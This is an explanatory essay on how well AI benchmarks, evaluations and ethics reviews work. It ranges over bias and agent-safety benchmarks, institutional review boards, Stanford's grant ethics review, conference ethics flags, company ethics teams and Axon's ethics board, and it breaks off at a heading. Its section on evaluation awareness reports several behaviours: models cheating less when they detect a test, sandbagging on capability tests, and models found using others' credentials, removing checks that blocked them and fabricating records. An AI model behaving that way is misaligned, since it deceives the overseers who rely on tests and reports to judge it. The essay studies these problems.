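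One of Desai and colleagues' examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove the benchmarks are bad, because bias and refusal may each cover several different things. If so, no single score can represent either one.

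A scoring rule can also reward a useless judge. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time earns a score of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. A reviewer who did the same would stop every defective system and every sound one, so d and f would both be 100%.

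The benchmarks in this study also ranked different models as safest. Of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but it correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. Since AgentHarm counts completed steps, a model may look restrained because it lacks the skill to complete them. Wang and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025 and ran each benchmark once, so their results are better evidence about the benchmarks than about today's models.

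### From the test to real use

A benchmark may measure the right thing in the wrong setting, as GS Yuasa's battery tests did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 143 of the benchmarks it surveyed, or 68%, test a model only on single exchanges. Real conversations are longer, and a model may refuse a request but give in after several follow-up questions.

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic raised this problem. In the paper's example, a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and the purpose becomes clear only from the whole conversation. A high refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses every question about suicide scores well but offers nothing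 to a person in distress. Anthropic recommends simulated conversations in which the model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

Testers often have little time to evaluate a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to test the biological abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and narrowed its assessment. Under the standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested.

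### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a battery, may behave differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, which lowers d because dangerous models pass. It may also behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, which raises f because models that would behave well in real use fail.

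A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates the first. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 had also cheated very little on most of peralice's other traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

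OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite pattern when they compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work (reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

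A model may also recognise a test and behave no differently. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. Yet awareness did not systematically affect the outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response in an evaluation might be to refuse, and then poured the hazardous liquid anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted and removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. The paper also describes other research suggesting that what a model has learned about evaluations in training can make it behave more safely even when it never mentions a test. A developer therefore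 cannot rule out the problem by searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a test.

A change in behaviour also does not prove that a model is hiding a plan. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that models may be giving researchers what they seem to want. Even when told they were serving real users, the models classified 15% to 55% of interactions as tests. Prompts in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes a scheming model would always act on its suspicion of being tested, which a sophisticated one might not do.

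For someone relying on an approval, the motive matters less than the effect on d. Suppose the strong review stops 80% of defective models that do not recognise the test but only 10% of those that do. If half of the defective models recognise it, d falls from 80% to 45%, and the chance that an approved model is defective rises from 5.3% to 13.3%. These figures are invented, and developers do not know the real ones. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic conceded in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

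The report also discusses "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. Because a model might do this, a failed attempt is weaker evidence about its abilities than a successful one. A model that breaks into a test network without help has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may not have shown its full ability.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. That decision was more informative than a pass would have been. More realistic tests may help, but OpenAI warns that a setting that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even replays of real conversations as tests when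 the simulated tools behave inconsistently.

Tests can still provide useful evidence. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. OpenAI also monitors models during training and use, and runs automated auditors that search for faults. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Monitoring real use is less artificial than a test, but it can reveal a fault only after people have started using the model.

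## Does ethics review change AI research?

Ethics review of AI research is only a few years old, but American institutions have had boards that review research on people since the 1970s. From 1932, the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men, some of them with syphilis, to record how the disease develops. It did not offer the infected men penicillin even after the drug became the standard treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress required institutions that applied for federal health research money to set up institutional review boards.

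A board checks that researchers have minimised the risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that participants will give informed consent. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and the research generally cannot begin without its approval.

### Do review boards protect people?

After fifty years, nobody has measured how well these boards protect people. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, reviewed 43 studies of American boards to find out what was known about how they function. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, cites their article and three other reviews in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) as evidence that there is still no validated measure of how well a board protects participants.

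Two federal agencies, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the Food and Drug Administration, oversee about 2,300 institutional review boards. Their inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, but neither agency has assessed whether the boards' reviews protect anyone. OHRP inspected an average of seven boards a year between 2010 and 2021, less than 1% of those it oversees. Its officials said recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems, but the Government Accountability Office thought it unclear whether that was because OHRP had inspected so few boards.

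It is hard to measure how well a board protects participants, because the researchers, their institution and the sponsor also protect them. Officials once considered a national database of medical harm to participants, but many commenters doubted that data from such varied studies would support general conclusions. A board that reviews cancer trials will see more harm than one that reviews questionnaires, however good it is. The government accepted GAO's recommendation to bring experts together to look for better measures, and the two agencies have since held a public webinar on the subject.

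No one has shown whether review boards protect people. To show that they don't, researchers would have to compare similar studies with and without review and find as much harm in both groups. That is difficult because the law requires review for most of the research where it would matter. A board's successes are also hard to see, because when it stops a dangerous study, there are no injuries to count. The lack of evidence would count against the boards only if researchers had looked for a benefit using methods likely to find one.

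*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises work by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at large medical institutions. The panels requested changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Such changes can inform participants about a danger but do not remove it. The panels often asked for changes to the research design too, but half the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Where a study posed more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not discuss how to reduce it.

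### The study that GAO invented

GAO reports that experts have proposed several indirect ways to assess review boards, including peer audits, surveys, and mock studies that show whether a board notices ethical problems. None is widely used yet, but GAO had already sent out a mock study of its own. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how his investigators had invented a company, a researcher, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several that the FDA classes as posing a significant risk. The plan for testing it on people was vague, and the investigators forged the researcher's CV and medical licence.

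They sent the plan to three commercial boards. The first asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study unanimously, noting in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". It had accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, which it could have checked in a public database, and it never asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned. The second board asked for those results. The third rejected the plan unanimously, and one member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

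GAO's test shows that the same plan could get opposite verdicts from different boards. It also shows that a board can catch one kind of fault and miss another, because none of the three questioned the forged CV or licence. But one approval out of three doesn't tell us how often boards approve bad studies. Even if GAO had chosen the boards at random, the result would be compatible with a true approval rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%, and it actually picked boards that asked for less initial paperwork, which may be laxer than most.

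Researchers who can choose their reviewer may choose a quick one. GAO's investigators invented a review board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired about its services.

Coast IRB, the Colorado board that approved the fictitious study, said in a statement quoted by ProPublica that it had been mistaken "despite the best of intentions". It agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and later closed.

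### Stanford's review before funding

Even an excellent review board would miss much of what worries people about AI. Many AI projects involve no human participants, and federal rules tell American boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) surveyed 22 countries and found that eight require boards to consider the implications for society, 13 permit it, and only the United States forbids it.

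Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020. Researchers who apply to a large AI grant programme at the university must submit a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*). Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing each risk, including specific design decisions.

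The grant programme first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read each one and either pass it or ask the researchers to respond. The programme releases the money only when this process is complete. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the programme makes the final decision.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several. When a panel refuses nothing, the value of its review depends on whether reviewers obtained real changes during the process.

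A project on AI tutors made fairly specific commitments. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students.

The outcome was weaker for a device that would detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After meeting with one of the panel's chairs, the researchers explained how they would protect the data and promised to describe the device's privacy features and their importance in every paper. The panel accepted this, but a company could still read the papers and build the device without those features.

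#### What the researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants. Of the 26 who responded, 15 (58%) agreed that the review had influenced their project's design, five of them only "somewhat". *Ethics and society review*, the journal version, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that share. All 26 were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose proposals had passed without a response would do so only if it were compulsory.

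Self-reports can reveal changes that no document records, such as a risky application that a team dropped, but they are less good at showing what caused a change. A researcher may credit the review with something she would have done anyway, or may be generous to colleagues who influence her next grant. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied to the programme because it included the review. The confidence interval accounts for the small sample but not for these problems.

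The 58% figure also doesn't account for people who did not reply. Nobody from 12 of the 35 projects completed the survey. If one researcher from each of those 12 had replied that the review had no influence, the figure would fall to 39%.

Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change to their research, and one of them was considering rebuilding a project on smart buildings around privacy. Six expected the review to shape their work but were at too early a stage to say how. Five saw no change. The last had already collected the data that the panel asked about, so it was too late to do anything. One engineer described the final exchange with the panel as "busy work", because the questions were never going to alter the design.

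Willingness to return is weaker evidence of influence, since people may happily repeat a review that requires little of them. Also, 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, which would be a reason to return even if the review had changed nothing. But everyone surveyed whom the panel had asked for a response would voluntarily go through the review again, so the extra work does not seem to have put them off.

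The panel's written comments provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the researchers' opinions. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. The review therefore produced new information, whether or not the researchers used it.

#### Lessons from later years

By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which runs the grant programme. Bias came up in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In the first year, many researchers complained about having to start from a blank page, so the form now includes common questions and examples of risks with ways to reduce them.

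One team was developing a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples helped the team realise that someone could use the program to design poisons. The researchers offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to do more. They consulted officials, industry leaders and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the panel for advice, which led the panel to develop guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

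Stanford HAI wrote this account to persuade the National Science Foundation, a federal funder, to ask applicants about possible harm. The institute admits that extra review takes time and expertise, and suggests that adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel may take fewer resources than creating a separate process. The account describes promising cases but doesn't count how many projects changed, so it can't be used to check the first year's 58%.

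### Ethics review at conferences

AI conferences review research when it is nearly finished. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harm. That year the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others on conditions.

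These reviews clearly changed some publication decisions. The impact statements are harder to assess, and studies of them found that authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations. Neither the statements nor the decisions show what happened to the research afterwards.

Nishi and colleagues tried to find out by following papers from one conference to the next. They used ICLR, another leading AI conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. ICLR reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for an ethical problem. The researchers found 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

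Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of authors before resubmitting it, so the researchers searched a database of publications for likely matches. They compared 601 pairs by hand and confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each one, they identified the ethical concern in the original review and checked whether the corresponding part of the paper had changed.

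| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

"Procedures" covers matters such as consent, oversight and access to data, while "methods" covers the data, models and experiments themselves. A longer discussion of harms with no change to the experiments counted as a change in wording. In 76 papers, 17% of the total, the changes were more substantial. Some authors had removed identifying details from data, restricted access to it, obtained approval from an institutional review board or added safety tests.

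#### Why concessions disappear

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often conceded a point to reviewers during the discussion period, when reviewers can still raise their scores, and then left the concession out of the next version. After ICLR rejects a paper, its reviewers have no further influence over it, and the next conference appoints new reviewers, who may never learn of the earlier objections.

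The new reviewers may not notice the problem. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised it. If each reviewer had a one in four chance of doing so, a new panel of four would miss it 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The real figure is probably higher, since the study includes only papers that somebody had flagged. Even in the first review, an ethical objection doesn't always come with a lower score. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics scored the paper higher than the reviewers who had no ethical concern.

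The researchers invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and three agreed. One said the revisions were mostly extra tables and measurements, and that reviews serve "mostly to filter out papers". Another had cut the disputed material, rewritten the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people to relabel data, but still saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation. The third had rewritten the introduction and summary but left the methods essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three volunteers can't represent AI researchers in general, but their accounts suggest how an author can revise a paper extensively without seeing the review as a reason to do different research.

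#### What the 17% leaves out

The 446 resubmissions are 24% of the flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. The share of projects that changed in response to the flag could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the other 1,411 did, to 80%, if all of them did. The missing projects include any that authors abandoned because of the flag, which would be the largest change a review could cause. Others may not have reappeared yet, or may have changed so much that the search failed to find them.

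The study also leaves out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Reviewers had some power over these papers until the final decision, so the authors may have made more of the requested changes. Both omissions could make ethics flags look less effective than they are.

Flags could also look more effective than they were if authors changed a method for technical reasons or because a co-author asked them to. The researchers did not compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones to see how often such changes happen anyway. Four of them sorted the papers into categories and met regularly to keep their judgements consistent, but they did not report how often they agreed.

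An unchanged paper is also not necessarily a failure. A reviewer may have misunderstood the work, and in six of the 25 cases the researchers read closely, the authors were already following the relevant practice. Sometimes new wording is the right remedy, for instance when a paper exaggerates what its system can safely do. The study is good evidence that authors who resubmit flagged work usually leave the methods and procedures alone, but it doesn't establish that flags change only 17% of the research they apply to.

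### Timing and what a reviewer can withhold

The three kinds of review differ in when they take place and in what they can refuse to give.

| Scheme | When it takes place | What the reviewers can withhold | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | Before the study begins | Permission to start | Many changes to consent forms, but no measure of protection |
| Stanford's review | Before the grant is paid | The grant, if the programme agrees | 58% of respondents reported some influence |
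| Conference review | After most of the work is done | Publication at that conference | 17% of traced resubmissions changed methods or procedures |

The last two rows measure influence differently, so they don't show that early review works three times as well as late review. The Stanford figure records researchers' opinions and includes slight influence, while the ICLR figure comes from comparing papers and counts only substantial changes. The Stanford researchers had also won their grants, whereas the ICLR authors had failed to get published.

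There are still good reasons to review early. A team that has not yet collected its data can easily change how it does so, and even at Stanford one researcher heard from the panel too late. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require a short ethics submission before the full paper. But early reviewers judge a plan that researchers may not follow, whereas conference reviewers can examine what the team did. Stanford's organisers intended to ask for updates in the annual reports that grant holders already write.

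A reviewer's power also depends on whether the applicant can go elsewhere. If one conference rejects a paper, its authors can submit it to another. Bernstein and colleagues argue that their scheme doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers can seek other funding, but that also means a determined team can avoid the review. GAO's invented board attracted a customer because companies could choose which board to ask for approval.

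Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper to a conference should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flags and say whether they changed the research or disputed the objection. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern without passing on the old review or its scores. Authors whose paper was wrongly flagged could explain the mistake, but they would have to do so more than once.

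A researcher could learn more about early review by applying the ICLR method at Stanford. The panel has a written record of each proposal's risks and promised safeguards, which the researcher could compare with the papers and software the project eventually produced. Doing the same for similar projects funded by other grants would help show which safeguards the teams would have adopted without the review.

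## What do ethics teams inside companies change?

Stanford's panel could recommend withholding a grant, and a conference can reject a paper. Reviewers inside a company usually work for the same company as the people whose work they review, so they can block only what the company lets them block.

### How a product review works

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one such process. A product team answers a short set of factual questions, and an automated system uses the answers to select the rules the product must meet. This initial sorting matters because Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, about ten every working day. If a team gets an answer wrong, its product may receive less scrutiny than it should. Microsoft has added quality checks to this step.

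The hospital program would also count as a "sensitive use", Microsoft's label for cases where the foreseeable use or misuse of a product could greatly affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Teams must report sensitive uses to the company's Office of Responsible AI and take extra steps, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing with the OECD. Teams submitted more than 450 sensitive uses for review in the same twelve months.

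Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, describe what happens next at companies with an established review. The product team hands over documents such as a risk assessment, fairness test results and benchmark comparisons. Specific people approve each stage, and senior managers sometimes read the documents closely enough to suspect that a team has picked only flattering data. The reviewers and the team then negotiate changes to reduce the risks. In the hospital example, the team might retrain the program on data from more varied patients or let a nurse overrule it. The team must make essential changes before the release, but slower ones can wait for a later version.

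Reviewers can take disagreements to senior managers. Microsoft's programme reports to its senior managers through quarterly meetings with a Responsible AI Council, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The council's members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering and sales, so some are also responsible for the products under review.

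Ahlawat and colleagues found that the product team makes the final decision. The main exception is the law. One interviewee said that when a company lawyer calls something a legal requirement, that overrides "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

### What ethics staff say about their influence

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The staff found most colleagues friendly and willing to help. But executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and the ethics staff had no authority to delay a launch, so concerns that might delay one were likely to go unaddressed. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when it was too late for major changes. Interviewees who had joined a project at the design stage reported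 better experiences, and some of their suggestions shaped the product.

Ethics staff also struggled because their companies rewarded measurable results. James (a pseudonym), a doctoral student on an internship, had to look for proof that harm connected with his company's platform would cost the company more than preventing it. He couldn't recall seeing evidence that strong, and without it the company kept making changes that increased the time people spent on the platform. His team also had three bosses in his three months there, so he had trouble finding out what earlier staff had tried.

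When ethics staff gave engineers software for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer. Some managers saw no need for help. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

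People who raised concerns could also put themselves at risk. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his former employer, left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Some employers may have improved their protections since. Microsoft, for example, updated its whistleblower policy in the past year to cover concerns about AI.

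Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Some of these companies required ethics review. At one, review was optional at first, and ethics staff had to ask teams one by one to take part until senior managers made it compulsory. Even where reviews were routine, the staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures had three months to examine a major product and recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

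Many disputes ended in a partial change. In one case, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it saw the disputed function as a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Teams in a hurry tended to choose quick fixes. One company added a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. Staff had already known about some of the faults that made the news after a launch, but the company had not made them a priority.

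Ethics staff had more success when they could present a concern as a legal risk, a product flaw or a response to a scandal. Kate, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. During a crisis, companies gave ethics staff more control than usual, and some of what they built continued afterward. For instance, one engineer's method of sorting sensitive content during periods of unrest grew into a broader project.

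Concerns that fitted none of these descriptions rarely led to action. One product manager saw almost no way to start work on a fairness problem if it carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product's results. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because the audience was too small to affect the product team's main targets. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product that a company can launch.

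Not every interviewee objected to this division of labour. The applied scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the decision, since they also had to consider the model's cost and its benefits to users. A reviewer responsible only for preventing harm might block a useful product over a small risk. But product managers also have an interest in launching on time.

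Both studies rely on people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Dissatisfied staff may have been more eager or more afraid to take part, so it is hard to say which way this skews the results. One of that study's four authors worked at Google Research. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people who worked on ethics but not the product leaders who overruled them, and the interviewees often knew little about how the final decisions were made. The studies explain how a company can lose track of a concern, but they can't show how often this happens.

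### A review of 161 studies

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 about people who build AI. They found progress in several areas and obstacles that persisted throughout the period.

| Subject | Progress | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | More practitioners know about ethical problems and consider them important | Many lack the training to deal with them |
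| Organisation | Specialist jobs and routine procedures are replacing improvised efforts | Companies still put product development first when they allocate staff, time and money |
| Tools | More teams use checklists, guidelines and fairness software | Many tools are too general for a particular product |
| Outsiders | More teams consult users and experts | Users usually come in after the main features are final |

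The change is clearest in fairness testing. In the early studies, many developers did no fairness testing, and some discovered bias by chance. Since 2023, many have reported that their companies have regular procedures for this testing. At some companies, good documentation of how models perform now counts towards employees' performance targets. Comparing studies from different years is risky because they covered different people, but one researcher, Vaast, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They also thought people around them were taking AI ethics more seriously than before.

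More procedures don't always mean better ones. Some developers tried to remove sex bias from a model by deleting people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details. Others ran every fairness test in a software package without understanding the results, then picked tests to argue that the model was fair. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews would turn into box-ticking because they had so little time and money.

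More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. The share of companies that do this may differ from the share of studies that mention it, because several studies may have covered the same large employers. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, so the findings mostly describe Western companies.

The larger problem is how researchers gathered the evidence. Deng and colleagues counted 106 studies that used interviews and 28 that used surveys, but only two that ran controlled experiments. The review is good evidence that ethics work has become more common and more formal, but much weaker evidence on whether products are safer or fairer as a result, because people can accurately describe their company's new procedures without knowing what difference the procedures made.

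Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company has a large ethics programme, and all nine had already published research of the kind they reviewed. They may be inclined to see progress in the field. But they also report its failings, and they describe the lack of support from employers as perhaps the most salient challenge.

A large company could test whether early ethics review changes products more often by choosing at random which projects meet the ethics staff at the design stage and which at the usual time. People who didn't know which group a project belonged to would then compare the original plan with the finished product and record any substantial changes. If early review changed 30% of products and review at the usual time changed 20%, the company would need about 290 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Microsoft reviews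 that many in less than three months.

### Review by Microsoft's and Meta's own staff

The companies in the interview studies are anonymous, so the studies can't show what a particular ethics body achieved. Public cases can show this, but outsiders need a way to judge how much power the reviewers had. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, argue that an ethics office is more than a symbol if and only if it has power within the organisation. On the theory they adopt, a powerful office must help the organisation cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and do work that other departments depend on. Abolishing such an office would cause significant disruption.

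Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI appears to have some power, because teams with a sensitive use must notify it and take extra steps. It has received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, but that count doesn't show what the reviews changed. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the work as "hands-on counseling", which suggests that much of it is advice.

Microsoft also says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. The reviewers may have brought about those refusals and so changed what Microsoft built, but executives could also have turned the applications down for legal or commercial reasons. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the reviewers recommended in each case, and how many of the 1,900 submissions went ahead unchanged,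 went ahead with changes or stopped.

The Meta staff who approved chatbot rules allowing romantic roleplay with children could have objected but didn't. Their approval suggests that they had some formal say over the document, but Meta changed the rules because Reuters asked about them, not because the reviewers used their power. The case also shows a limit of Biddle and colleagues' test, because an office can have power as they define it and still approve bad rules.

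### Outside advisers at Google and Axon

Other companies have asked outsiders for advice. In March 2019, Google announced an external council to consider difficult questions under its AI principles, such as those about face recognition. The members were unpaid, the council was to meet four times a year, and Google's research and development teams could ignore its recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days because people inside and outside the company objected to its members.

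Biddle and colleagues treat the council as a good example of a symbolic ethics office. It had little formal power, but it barely had time to give any advice, so we can't tell from its collapse whether Google would have listened. The collapse does show how easily a company can abolish a body that no other department depends on. Internal teams are vulnerable too. Companies laid off several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, some before the study began and others after their interviews.

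Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board for several years. The board could only advise, but its advice seems to have had an effect. In 2019 its first report concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), and Axon decided against using it. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, recalls that police agencies wanted the technology at the time. The decision was more than a gesture, because Axon was turning away likely customers. Board members also believed they had persuaded the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

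Three years later, Axon went against the board's advice. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need. On 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras.

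Axon had committed to consulting the board but made the announcement without doing so. Barry Friedman, then the board's chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public first (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine of the 12 members resigned (Fortune, 2022). They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always understood their role as "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had gone too far.

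Axon halted the drone plan as members of its ethics board left, according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. The members' vote and their right to be consulted had not stopped the announcement, but their public departure probably helped to stop the project. They could leave only once, and afterward they could no longer see what Axon was considering and warn the public and legislators about it. By September 2023, Axon had bought a company that made military drones.

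Face recognition also returned in December 2025, when Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began a limited trial of body cameras that use it (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). According to Malwarebytes, the software compares people near an officer with 6,341 people already flagged in the police system, but doesn't report matches to the officer wearing the camera. The police and Axon say they will delete images that don't match.

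The board's advice helped keep the technology off Axon's cameras for about six years, but it was never a permanent ban. Smith describes the 2019 decision as "not yet", so a new trial would be consistent with it if the technology has improved enough. He calls the Edmonton project early field research, not a product launch. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. He now has to argue from outside the company that nobody should use such technology without a clear indication of its benefits.

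## Do published safety frameworks bind their authors?

Axon's board could only advise the company. A safety framework looks like a firmer commitment, because the developer publishes in advance which model abilities will require it to add safeguards or stop. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve of them have done so.

A working framework has a capability threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, a required safeguard, a person who decides, and a procedure for changing the rules. How tightly it binds the company depends mostly on who decides and who can change the rules.

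### From a test result to a decision

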